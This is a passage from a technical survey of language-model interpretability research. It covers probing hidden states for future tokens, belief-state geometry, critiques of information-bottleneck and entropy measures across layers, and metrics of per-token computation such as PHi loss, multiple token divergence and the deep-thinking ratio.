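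- **Linear prediction.** They trained a linear map from the hidden state at "in" to the later token, or to the final hidden state that would produce it.
- **Transplant.** They inserted the hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let the model continue.
- **Transplant with a learned prompt.** They replaced the unrelated prompt with ten trained vectors, chosen to make the model reveal as much as possible about later tokens.

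The learned prompt worked best, matching the model's own prediction for the token after next more than 48% of the time. A bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before, matched it 20.1% of the time, and the linear maps reached only about 25% at the middle layer. The learned prompt was most accurate with hidden states from the middle layers, while accuracy for the immediate next token peaked at the last layer.

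The 48% figure overstates how much can be recovered from the hidden state alone. In the transplant experiments, the model also receives the tokens in between, so it already has "New" when it predicts "York". A stricter control would keep the same learned prompt and intervening token but replace the hidden state with an uninformative vector. Pal and colleagues also used only examples where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favors predictable text.

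Later studies find that the signal fades quickly. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary text in three models. Accuracy fell with each additional token ahead. At eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that uses only token frequencies.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) studied the reasoning that models write before an answer. In a model trained on the tasks, a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two steps, and less often after that. Longer foresight appeared only in tasks with a regular structure, such as working out whether a count is odd or even. The figures for an off-the-shelf model were much lower.

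*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Wu and colleagues that found little evidence of future tokens in small models and modest evidence in larger ones.

To choose between "a" and "an", a language model needs some information about the sound of the word that comes after. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied the linear version of *Future Lens* where the model makes this choice. In late layers, the word after the article was among the top five predictions about 90% of the time, far more often than at random positions.

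These accuracies alone don't show that a model prepares for later tokens. Training might lead it to compute something early only because later positions will use it, or the features that help predict the next token may also happen to be informative about the ones after it. *ParaScopes* (2025) calls the second possibility the "breadcrumbs" explanation. The article experiment fits the breadcrumbs explanation well, since the correct article depends on the upcoming noun. Rhyming verse is a better test of preparation, because the last word of a line restricts what can sensibly come before it. *ParaScopes* counts work that traced the computation behind such verse among the strongest evidence for planning.

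A negative result can be just as ambiguous. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained a small model on text from an artificial grammar and gave its probes the hidden states from all layers and all previous positions. The probes were clearly better than chance only for the next token. The probes could have been too weak, or the grammar could make later tokens hard to predict from the past. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign to later tokens at each point in the text.

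### A process with known answers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on artificial processes for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs. One process, called Mess3, has three hidden causes and produces the tokens A, B and C. At each step, it has a 90% chance of keeping the same cause and a 5% chance of switching to each of the others. Each cause makes a different token most likely. The model receives only the tokens.

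An ideal observer would keep a probability for each cause and update it after every token. If η is the current list of probabilities, and T(*x*) is the table of probabilities that the process produces token *x* while moving from one cause to another, the new list is

η′ = η T(*x*) / (sum of the entries of η T(*x*))

The observer starts by assigning each of the three causes a probability of one third. After seeing an A, it should update these to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Seeing a second A would change them to about 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. Seeing a B instead would give 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, because the earlier A is still evidence for the first cause.

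Three probabilities that sum to one correspond to a point in a triangle, with a corner for each cause. Each sequence of tokens gives one such point, and together the points form a fractal. The transformer had four layers and a width of 64. Shai and colleagues took its final-layer hidden states for every possible sequence of up to ten tokens and fitted a linear map from the 64 coordinates to the three probabilities. The mapped hidden states closely reproduced the fractal.

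Several controls support this result. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the architecture alone. A map fitted to 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. A map fitted after shuffling which belief belonged to which sequence sent every hidden state to the center of the triangle.

The beliefs vary in only two dimensions, so the triangle takes up two of the 64 available, and the rest of the vector may hold other information. The notable finding is that a linear map is enough to extract the belief from the hidden state. Hidden states can identify the whole sequence, so it is unsurprising that they contain enough information to work out the belief. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also contain this geometry in linear form, and interprets attention in transformers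 as moving information around within the triangle.

### Beliefs about more than the next token

Mess3 can't show that hidden states contain more than a next-token prediction, because the three next-token probabilities determine the belief exactly. The probability that the next token is A is 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability of the first cause, and the same formula links B and C to the other two causes.

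For this reason, Shai and colleagues also used a process called RRXOR, which repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Suppose an observer knows that a new group of three has just begun and has seen its first bit. Whether that bit was 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be either, so the next-token prediction is the same in both cases. But the second and third bits will match if the first was 0 and differ if it was 1, so an observer whose beliefs were the same in both cases would predict the third bit badly.

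RRXOR has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token prediction. A linear map recovered their arrangement from the trained transformer. Distances between next-token predictions explained only 31% of the variation in distances between the recovered beliefs, whereas distances between the true beliefs matched them well. The model therefore kept distinctions that did not affect its next prediction.

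However, the map worked only when the hidden states from all the layers were joined together. It failed on each layer separately, including the final one. So one position contained the full belief in linear form, but no single hidden state did. The final layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token, and attention can recover earlier bits from earlier positions when later predictions depend on them.

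Shai and colleagues suggest that to reach the lowest possible loss, a model needs at least one dimension for each hidden cause in the smallest description of the process. Real text presumably has far more hidden causes than any model has dimensions, so a language model could contain at most an approximation of the full belief in this form. Their experiments used only two or three different tokens, and they caution that the results may not carry over to large models.

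In a toy experiment from 2026, a transformer kept storing belief information that it no longer used. The experiment added a coin flip that affected the process for a while and then stopped mattering. The result of the flip remained readable in the residual stream long afterward. Removing the direction that encoded it sharply raised the loss while the coin still mattered, but had no effect on the model's predictions afterward.

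Narrowing the residual stream did not change this when there was only one coin. With many coins over six successive stages, the narrower models began to lose information, starting with the oldest coins. Attention may explain why the loss appeared only in the harder task, because the model can recompute a coin's result instead of carrying it forward as long as the evidence is still in the context. A model that must pass everything through one state, with no access to earlier positions, would be a stricter test of what is forgotten when capacity is limited.

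## How does information change from layer to layer?

By the strict definition, information barely changes from layer to layer. Nikolaou and colleagues and von Strauss proved that different texts almost never share a hidden state, so the vector at the last token identifies the whole text. If a text is one of 4,096 equally likely ones, the vectors at layer 1 and layer 32 each carry 12 bits about which one it is. Several studies plot curves of "information" that double or halve between layers, but those curves mostly measure how spread out the hidden states are, or how easily a simple probe can extract something from them.

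### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers ran into this problem earlier, in much smaller networks. According to the information bottleneck theory, a good representation keeps whatever helps to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. If X is the input, Y the label and T the representation, the ideal T minimizes

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y)

where I is mutual information and β sets how much information about the label is worth.

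Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this behavior in a network that sorted patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. Its neurons used the tanh function, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, the researchers treated each layer as a single variable and divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins. During training, the information each layer held about the input rose briefly and then slowly fell. They called the fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of gradient descent, and argued that it was largely why deep networks don't overfit.

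Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and found the same compression with tanh, but none with ReLU. The difference comes from the binning. As the weights grow, the outputs of a tanh neuron approach −1 and 1, until nearly all of them fall in the two end bins. The binned measurement then gives about one bit for the neuron, however finely its output varies within those bins. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they keep spreading over more bins. Saxe and colleagues also got compression when they removed the randomness from training, and they found that networks could generalize without compressing, and vice versa.

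The binned figures couldn't have been the true mutual information in any case. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018) point out that in a noiseless network with an activation function like tanh, the true value is infinite if the inputs are continuous and constant if they are discrete. With 4,096 input patterns, it is 12 bits at every layer and stage of training, for almost any weights. When they shrank the bins, the estimates converged to 12 bits.

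One of their examples shows that the estimates track how easily outputs can be told apart. A single neuron receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and learns to separate 3 from the rest. It computes roughly tanh(*w*(*x* − 2.3)), and *w* grows during training. If the four inputs are equally likely, the exact output always carries 2 bits. With added noise of standard deviation 0.01, all four outputs are still distinguishable at *w* = 0.3. At *w* = 1, the outputs for −3 and −1 are only 0.003 apart, so they merge and 1.5 bits remain. At *w* = 5, the output for 1 has merged with them too, which leaves 0.8 bits.

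The "compression" in these experiments was the clustering of inputs from the same class. Goldfeld and colleagues confirmed this on the original network by adding noise to every neuron, which makes the mutual information finite and able to change. The mutual information fell when clusters formed. With a penalty that prevented tight clusters, it did not fall, and accuracy was 98% instead of 97%. In a larger network for images of handwritten digits, whose layers are still narrower than a language model's, whole-layer estimates showed no compression because even two bins per neuron were enough to tell nearly all of 10,000 images apart.

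Geiger (2020) reviewed this literature in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* and also concluded that the reported compression is often geometric. He adds that estimates of mutual information can violate the data processing inequality even when the true values satisfy it. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) later tested networks with noisy layers and found no clear large-scale compression phase.

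Adding noise makes it possible to measure how information changes between layers, but the result depends on the noise. Multiplying a layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged. But noise of a fixed size is now ten times smaller relative to the outputs, so it hides less information. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that behave identically but have different mutual information for this reason. Hidden states usually get longer with depth, so a curve of information across layers has the same problem.

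### Information about the next token

The data processing inequality limits the information in a whole layer, but not at a single position. When attention brings "milk" to the position of "her", the vector there becomes much more informative about whether the next word is "tea" or "purse".

The movement of information from earlier positions doesn't explain curves that rise gradually over twenty layers, because one round of attention can reach every earlier position. After that round, the last vector almost always identifies the entire text, so from then on it carries all the information about the next word that the text does. The true curve therefore rises in a single step and then stays flat.

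The amount of information that a particular decoder can extract rises gradually. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of several models, using Wikipedia text. Perplexity fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Since perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits, cross-entropy fell from more than 13 bits per token to between 3.3 and 4.6. Most of the improvement came in the second half of the network.

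They also trained a linear classifier on each layer to answer multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network and then declined. Both tests used the same kind of hidden states, so whether measured information rises or falls in the late layers depends on the probe and the question. Both tests measure how easily information can be extracted from a layer. To show that a late layer had lost information, a study would have to find that more powerful probes, trained on more data, also fail to recover it.

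### Matrix-based entropy

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of coordinates, so many studies of language models use matrix-based entropy instead. It takes four steps:

1. Take *N* hidden states and compute the dot product of every pair, which gives an *N* × *N* table of similarities.
2. Divide the table by the sum of its diagonal.
3. Find the eigenvalues *p*₁, *p*₂, …, which now add up to one. Each is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one principal direction.
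4. Apply the entropy formula to them:

*S* = *p*₁ log₂(1/*p*₁) + *p*₂ log₂(1/*p*₂) + …

If four vectors are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, so the entropy is 0 bits. If they are perpendicular and equally long, each eigenvalue is 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four vectors. If they consist of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each appearing twice, the entropy is 1 bit.

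Matrix-based entropy measures spread, although its name and unit suggest information. For example, two equally likely texts might have vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.9. The eigenvalues are then 0.95 and 0.05, so the entropy is 0.29 bits. But because the vectors differ, seeing one of them is enough to identify its text, which is a full bit of information. A variant of the formula gives the logarithm of the participation ratio computed without subtracting the average vector, so matrix-based entropy belongs with the measures of linear dimension.

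### Why middle layers make better features

The best-known study to apply matrix-based entropy to language models is *Layer by Layer*, by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025). To find out which layer's hidden states work best as general-purpose descriptions of a text, they tested every layer on 32 tasks that involve classifying, clustering or ranking texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, Mamba and BERT, which processes text in both directions.

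In nearly every task, some intermediate layer scored higher than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of a few dozen layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain somewhat. However, the pattern also appeared in scores averaged over all 32 tasks, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues reproduced it on larger models.

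To explain the result, Skean and colleagues calculated seven measures at each layer. Prompt entropy is the matrix-based entropy of all the tokens in one text. Dataset entropy uses one average vector per text instead. Curvature is the average angle by which the path from token to token turns. Three others measure whether slightly altered copies of the same text, for instance with some characters swapped, have vectors that stay close together.

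In Pythia-410M, all the measures were strongly related to task scores, especially curvature and two of the measures based on altered copies, DiME and InfoNCE. The study used distance correlation, which detects any kind of relationship but doesn't indicate its direction. And two quantities that both change smoothly with depth will tend to be related even if neither affects the other. A more demanding test would use a measure to choose a layer in a new model, without looking at the task scores, and check whether that layer performs better than the middle one.

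Prompt entropy dips in the middle layers of Pythia, and the dip is deeper in larger versions. Skean and colleagues interpret this as the model filtering out noise while keeping what matters, and attribute the dip to next-token training. An image model trained to predict the next patch had the same dip, while in four image models trained with other methods, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layer.

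But the dip is weak evidence about most of the tokens, because massive activations at the first token distort the entropy as they do the participation ratio. If 1,000 tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the entropy is 10 bits, but making the first vector 100 times as long lowers it to 1.3 bits. Across several models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a correlation of −0.9 between layer-by-layer changes in the length of the first token's vector and changes in entropy. When they kept that vector short in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

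Skean and colleagues also found that the entropy fell sharply only after a block's output was added to the residual stream, and much less in the output itself. This fits the explanation, because the stream is where a huge vector would persist from layer to layer. The entropy pattern also depends on which vectors are measured. Schulte and Rügamer measured a similar entropy on last tokens, which leaves out the first token, and found a hump instead of a dip.

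Skean and colleagues also found that repeated tokens lowered the entropy in Pythia's middle layers, and that random tokens raised it, especially in the early layers. These tests can't separate information from spread, because a repetitive text has less of both. The most useful control would be removing the huge vector and running the 32 tasks again. If the middle layers kept their advantage, the dip in entropy couldn't be the reason for it.

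### A peak in predictive information

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, try to measure information about the next token specifically. Their method, InfoRidge, estimates two quantities from the hidden state at the last token:

- **Predictive information** is the mutual information between the hidden state after a given layer and the correct next token.
- **Incremental information gain** is the mutual information between what that layer adds to the hidden state and the correct next token.

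They scale all vectors to length 1 and build a table of similarities for the hidden states and another for the embeddings of the correct next tokens. The similarity of two vectors is e^(−*distance*²/2). Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a third, in which two examples count as similar only if both their hidden states and their next tokens are similar. The estimate is then

*S*(hidden states) + *S*(next tokens) − *S*(both)

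where *S* is matrix-based entropy. Each estimate uses 50 to 100 test examples.

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and two sizes of GPT-2 on family-relationship puzzles, commonsense questions and number sequences, though not every model on every task. Predictive information usually rose through the early and middle layers, peaked in the upper-middle ones and then fell. Incremental gain was also highest in the middle. When they cut GPT-2 Small from 12 layers to 8, estimated predictive information rose through the final layer instead of peaking earlier. They also had Qwen and Llama summarize news articles without fine-tuning, and compared the hidden states with the whole reference summary. In that test, the peak came sooner, in the early to intermediate layers.

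They interpret the peak as the point where a model's features are most general, and the decline as a shift toward memorized patterns. Their most detailed results are for GPT-2 Small on the number sequences. Each sequence increases by a constant step and wraps around at some limit, like the hours on a clock. The model trained on sequences that wrap around at 13, but the test also included other limits. Each accuracy figure comes from stopping the model after the given layer.

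| Layer | Predictive information | Accuracy, limit of 13 | Accuracy, other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.29 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 0.33 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.33 | 100% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 100% | 41.4% |

The estimate halves at the last layer, but the model still answers every sequence with a limit of 13 correctly. Those sequences have 13 equally likely answers, so the last hidden states must carry log₂ 13 = 3.7 bits about the answer. The estimate also doesn't track how well the model generalizes. Accuracy on other limits drops by 14 percentage points between layers 10 and 11, where the estimate doesn't change, but by only 1.5 points between layers 11 and 12, where the estimate halves.

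The estimate can fall without any loss of information because it depends on the angles between vectors. Suppose two examples have different next tokens, and the embeddings of those tokens are perpendicular. The formula gives 0.81 bits if the hidden states are also perpendicular, but only 0.26 bits if their cosine similarity is 0.9. In both cases the hidden state determines the next token, so the true value is 1 bit. Chang and colleagues got similar curves from two other similarity formulas, but those also depend on how close the vectors are.

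Another problem with incremental gain is that it can count information the previous hidden state already contained, whereas a true measure of gain would count only new information. If a layer doubled the hidden state, for example, it would add an exact copy of that state, and the measure would count all the information in the copy as gain.

InfoRidge therefore measures how closely the arrangement of the hidden states matches the arrangement of the next tokens, so its estimate reflects both how spread out the hidden states are and how easily the next token can be read from them. Two controls would test whether it measures information. Stretching the hidden states along some directions loses no information, so it should leave the estimate unchanged. Shuffling the next tokens among the examples breaks their link to the hidden states, so the estimate should drop to about zero.

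Another experiment by Chang and colleagues gives better evidence that late layers specialize, because it doesn't rely on the estimate. They froze the fine-tuned models and trained only one number per layer, which scales what that layer adds to the residual stream. The last layers got more weight when these numbers were trained on data like the fine-tuning set than when they were trained on data unlike it. The exception was Llama on the number sequences, where the last layer's weights were similar in both cases.

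### Counting bits with a binary autoencoder

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, turn each hidden state into a string of zeros and ones and estimate the entropy of the strings. Their autoencoder has four times as many units as the hidden state has coordinates. Each unit outputs 0 or 1, and a decoder reconstructs the hidden state from the result. Training penalizes reconstruction error, the entropy of each unit and correlations between units. If the units were independent, the total entropy would be the sum over the units, and a unit that is 1 with probability *p* would contribute

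*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*)) bits

The paper prints only the first of these two terms, which would give a fair coin an entropy of half a bit instead of one. Its test results suggest the totals are right anyway. For the test, Cho and colleagues made artificial vectors by adding a random subset of *r* perpendicular directions. Each direction had an even chance of being included, so the true entropy was *r* bits. The estimates matched this closely for values of *r* up to 512.

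Cho and colleagues ran 262,144 texts through Llama-3.2-1B and trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and token position, with positions doubling from the 1st token to the 1,024th. At every layer, the entropy grew with the length of the text so far and then leveled off. Deeper layers leveled off later and at higher values, but all the estimates were below 700 bits. They conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth, and that the model discards or distorts whatever exceeds it.

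A likely explanation for this limit is that older tokens leave traces too small for the autoencoder to reproduce. The autoencoder measures how many bits it takes to describe the hidden states approximately, so a detail that barely affects the reconstruction error adds nothing to the total. The vector is wide enough to hold more, since Kuratov and colleagues stored about 2,100 bits in a single input vector of the same model. There is also no good evidence that the model discards the excess, because different texts still give different hidden states.

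The figures are also correct only if the units are independent, which the training penalty does not guarantee because it discourages correlations only between pairs of units. Telling 262,144 texts apart takes only 18 bits, so an estimate of several hundred bits describes a much larger population of possible texts.

As a control on the language model itself, Cho and colleagues fed it random sequences of *r* tokens, each chosen from two possible tokens, so that the input contained exactly *r* bits. They expected estimates of at most *r* bits, and the results at layer 12 were consistent with this. They consider this a weak test, because the model might have lost some of the input before layer 12. But if the last hidden state still identifies the sequence, it carries all *r* bits, and any shortfall in the estimate comes from the autoencoder. Repeating the test at every layer and for longer sequences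 would show whether the leveling-off comes from the method.

The entropy estimate can also fall while the information rises, as an experiment by Cho and colleagues shows. They gave the model film reviews to classify, with up to eight labeled examples in the prompt. More examples lowered the entropy at the last token, and they concluded that in-context learning works by removing irrelevant information. But prompts with eight different reviews vary far more than prompts with none, and the last hidden state still distinguishes them, so it must carry more bits in total. The examples probably made the largest components of the hidden states more alike from prompt to prompt. One could test whether the model had removed the details of the earlier reviews by changing a single known detail in one of them and checking whether a trained probe can still recover it from the last hidden state.

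## How much computation does a model do at each token?

A dense language model uses all its weights for every token, so it does nearly the same amount of arithmetic whether the next word is obvious or hard to work out. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate how much of that arithmetic makes a difference. PHi loss measures new information in the hidden states, multiple token divergence measures how far the predictions of a shortcut that uses less computation differ from the full model's, and the deep-thinking ratio measures the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers. Studies using these measures have reached conflicting results on whether correct solutions take more computation than wrong ones.

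### Why loss and operation counts fall short

A high next-token loss, the surprisal of the token that actually came next, doesn't imply that a model did a lot of computation. In random text where every token in Llama 3's vocabulary is equally likely, the loss is about 17 bits per token, and no computation can lower it. A model that has memorized a common software license can predict its text with almost no loss and almost no computation. An intermediate loss could come from a mixture of random and memorized text, or from a pattern that takes a lot of computation to find. The correlation between a prompt's loss and the dimension of its hidden states therefore doesn't show that dimension measures computation.

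Counting operations doesn't help either. *AgentTTS* (2025) gives an approximate formula for generating one token:

operations ≈ 2*M* + 4*LDt*

Here *M* is the number of weights outside the embeddings, *L* the number of layers, *D* the width and *t* the number of preceding tokens. The first term counts one multiplication and one addition per weight. The second counts the operations used to attend to earlier tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first term is about 14 billion operations. The second is 0.5 billion after 1,000 tokens and equals the first after about 27,000. It is a larger share of the total in narrower models. In the training runs of *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026), which used sequences of 4,096 tokens, attention took up 25% to 47% of the compute. The amount of computation at each token depends on the token's position and not on its difficulty.

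Some experimental models vary the amount of computation per token by applying the same layers repeatedly and letting each token stop after a different number of rounds. In the larger test of *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026), which used educational web pages, spaces stopped after 3.58 rounds on average and words after 4.25. Numerals stopped earlier than words in that test but ran the longest in a smaller test on simple stories. A standard model runs every layer for every token, so researchers have to infer from the layers' outputs how much of that computation is useful for each token.

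### New information: PHi loss

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, measure how much of each hidden state one could not have predicted from the earlier ones. They insert an extra layer, the PHi layer (for "prediction of hidden states"), partway through the model. It has four parts:

1. An encoder turns the hidden state *h*ₜ into a normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate.
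2. A random draw from this distribution gives the code *z*ₜ. The randomness limits how much information the code can carry.
3. A predictor, consisting of one transformer layer, estimates the distribution of *z*ₜ from the earlier codes alone.
4. A decoder converts *z*ₜ back into a hidden state, and the remaining layers use this in place of the original.

The PHi loss at position *t* is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

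PHi loss = KL( encoder's distribution given *h*ₜ ‖ predictor's distribution given *z*₁, …, *z*ₜ₋₁ )

If the predictor predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for a single coordinate, and the encoder gives the same distribution, the loss is zero. If the encoder instead gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is 1.2 bits. With a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation of 0.5, the loss is 7 bits.

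Training minimizes the sum of this loss and the ordinary next-token loss, which is now computed from the decoded hidden states. The code should therefore keep whatever helps to predict later tokens and drop the rest. Random text can score low because each token, though new, doesn't help to predict the next one.

Herrmann and colleagues first trained small models from scratch with a PHi layer in the middle. One was a transformer with 12 layers and a width of 768, and the other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time. The training data mixed four tasks:

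- **Memorized sequences** came from a fixed set of ten random strings.
- **Memorized programs** were strings generated by one of ten fixed automata. An automaton here is a set of states connected by arrows, each labeled with a token. It generates text by following arrows at random and writing down their labels.
- **New automata** also generated strings, but each sequence used an automaton that the model had never seen. To predict well, the model had to work out the automaton's structure from the examples so far.
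- **Random sequences** had no structure at all.

Next-token loss was low for both memorized tasks, intermediate for new automata and highest for random sequences. PHi loss was high only for new automata, in both types of network.

A further test varied the difficulty. Herrmann and colleagues define the complexity of an automaton as the number of bits needed to write it down. With *n* states, *m* arrows and *v* different tokens chosen from a vocabulary of *V*, this is

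log₂(number of ways to choose *v* tokens from *V*) + *m*(2 log₂ *n* + log₂ *v*)

because each arrow has a start, an end and a label. An automaton with 8 states, 16 arrows and 8 tokens takes 16 × 9 = 144 bits, plus a few to specify the tokens. Complex automata also tend to produce less predictable text, so the test had to separate complexity from ordinary loss. Across 1,000 new automata, the partial correlation between PHi loss and complexity, controlling for next-token loss, was 0.37. PHi loss therefore accounts for about 14% of the variation in complexity that next-token loss leaves unexplained.

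### PHi loss in a pretrained model

In a more realistic test, Herrmann and colleagues froze the weights of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and trained a PHi layer at one depth at a time, trying every second layer. When the PHi layer followed an early layer, its code carried almost no information and the model's predictions became much worse. After layers 18 to 24 of 28, it barely worsened predictions, and PHi loss was higher for unfamiliar stories and private computer code than for multiplication tables, software licenses and shuffled words. But the researchers chose those layers because PHi loss separated the texts best there, and the test set was small, with three licenses, ten stories and files from a single codebase.

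They also measured PHi loss on the worked solutions in MATH, a collection of competition problems rated from level 1 to level 5. The correlation between PHi loss and difficulty, controlling for next-token loss, was 0.079. This is statistically significant because there are so many problems, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation, so PHi loss would be almost useless for telling whether a particular problem is hard.

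PHi loss is also a poor count of bits. In theory it is a code length, just as next-token loss is, but Herrmann and colleagues note that hidden states currently take many more bits to encode than tokens do. They think the most likely reason is that hidden states have so many dimensions. The excess comes from the predictor's errors, which add up over hundreds of coordinates even when each is small. It can't be information about the text, because hidden states never carry more bits than the text that produced them.

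The training objective also penalizes long codes only weakly. For the models trained from scratch, Herrmann and colleagues averaged the divergence over the code's 768 coordinates instead of summing it, so an extra bit of code added only 1/768 as much to the objective as an extra bit of next-token loss. Comparisons between tasks can still be informative, but the absolute values depend on such choices.

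Copying can raise PHi loss because it takes many bits of storage, even though it takes hardly any reasoning. In another experiment, the sequences consisted of random strings that each appeared twice. The second copy is easy to predict, but only if information about the first has passed through the PHi layer. The transformer's PHi loss rose as a result, although it stayed well below the level for new automata. Conversely, working out whether a long number is prime may take a great deal of computation, but the answer is one bit. PHi loss is therefore closer to a measure of how much new information a model stores for later use than of how much computation it does.

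### Failure of a shortcut: multiple token divergence

The PHi layer adds noise to the model, needs its own training and gives different results depending on where it sits. Herrmann, Alcaide and colleagues proposed a simpler measure in *Multiple Token Divergence* (December 2025). Their measure compares the model's prediction with that of a small shortcut, typically a single transformer block. If the two predictions are nearly the same, the full stack of layers probably wasn't doing anything complex.

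multiple token divergence (MTD) = KL( full model's next-token prediction ‖ shortcut's prediction )

Suppose the model must predict the word after "She poured milk into her". The shortcut receives the final hidden state the full model computed at "into" and the embedding of "her", but not the hidden state the full model computes at "her". If the full model has the right probabilities for the four words in the earlier example and the shortcut gives each a quarter, the MTD is again 0.25 bits.

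Some models already include such a shortcut, which developers add to improve training or to speed up text generation. To speed up generation, the shortcut predicts tokens that the full model then checks. Measuring MTD in these models takes no extra training.

MTD and PHi loss can differ greatly on the same text. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a model trained on two kinds of sequences, one made of random tokens and the other of a single particular token repeated. The model needs one bit of information to know which kind it is reading, so PHi loss should be low. But learning that bit changes the prediction from equal probability for every token to certainty. If the shortcut hasn't seen the latest token, it can still give every token equal probability, and the MTD can reach log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for Llama 3.

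Giving the shortcut the latest token's embedding mostly solves this problem, because the shortcut can then make such easy changes itself. The rest should come from processing that a single block can't imitate. To check this, Herrmann and colleagues trained small transformers on the four earlier tasks plus copying, and tried both measures with and without access to the latest embedding. MTD with access separated the tasks best. It was high for new automata and low for everything else, including copied random text. Without access, it was also high for memorized programs, where the model only has to recognize one of ten automata. Access didn't improve PHi loss as a measure.

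MTD with access also had the strongest partial correlation with the complexity of new automata, at 0.524. Without access, the correlation was negative, so the choice of inputs to the shortcut matters as much as the choice between MTD and PHi loss.

The relationship is weaker on real math problems. Herrmann and colleagues used MiMo-7B, a Xiaomi model with a built-in shortcut. On the worked solutions in MATH, MTD had a correlation of 0.179 with difficulty, while next-token loss had a correlation of −0.249. Solutions to harder problems were more predictable token by token, but the shortcut matched the full model less closely on them. Next-token loss is the stronger indicator of difficulty here, although in the opposite direction from what one would expect if loss measured effort. This is possibly because harder problems have longer solutions, and longer solutions may reuse more of their own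 notation, which would lower the average loss.

The pattern also held for solutions the model wrote itself, where MTD's partial correlation with difficulty was 0.199. It was much weaker in Mistral 7B, which has no built-in shortcut. Herrmann and colleagues trained shortcuts of one, two and three blocks for Mistral, and the partial correlations for its own solutions were 0.04 to 0.05.

MTD depends on the size of the shortcut. In Mistral, enlarging the shortcut from one block to three lowered average MTD by about a fifth. MTD would fall to zero with a powerful enough shortcut, and would add little information beyond next-token loss with a very weak one. Its correlations with difficulty barely changed across the three sizes, so comparisons made with one fixed shortcut seem fairly reliable.

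High divergence does not necessarily mean useful computation, though. MiMo's shortcut had an average next-token loss of 1.425, only 0.08 above the full model's 1.345, but the average MTD was 0.469. If the full model's probabilities had matched the text perfectly, the gap in loss would have equaled the MTD. Much of the divergence therefore came from changes that did not improve prediction of the actual text.

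### Late settling: the deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, look at how late in the stack a prediction takes shape. They apply the logit lens to every layer and compare each provisional prediction *q* with the final one, *p*, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*p*, *q*) = *H*((*p* + *q*)/2) − ½*H*(*p*) − ½*H*(*q*)

Here *H* is entropy, and (*p* + *q*)/2 is the average of the two predictions. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 bit if they have no tokens in common. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence drops to 0.5 or less. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the stack, the token counts as a deep-thinking token. In a 36-layer version of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS model, this means layers 31 to 36. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a response's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

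This is a loose definition of settling. If the final prediction is certain, a layer meets the threshold as soon as it gives the predicted token a probability of about 30%. A token also counts as settled once any layer meets the threshold, even if later layers move away from the final prediction.

In one example, the model's predictions of words such as "and" and "is" settled in fairly shallow layers, while its predictions of numbers after "+" or "=" settled much deeper. The answer, "13", settled late when it first appeared and gradually earlier as the model repeated it. This fits the idea that predictions settle later when they need more computation, because the model has to calculate the answer once but can copy it afterward.

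Chen and colleagues compared the ratio with accuracy on two years of AIME and one of HMMT, both math competitions for high school students, and on graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They tested two sizes of GPT-OSS, each at three levels of reasoning effort, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each model answered every question 25 times. The researchers sorted the responses into five equal groups by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with the accuracy of each group.

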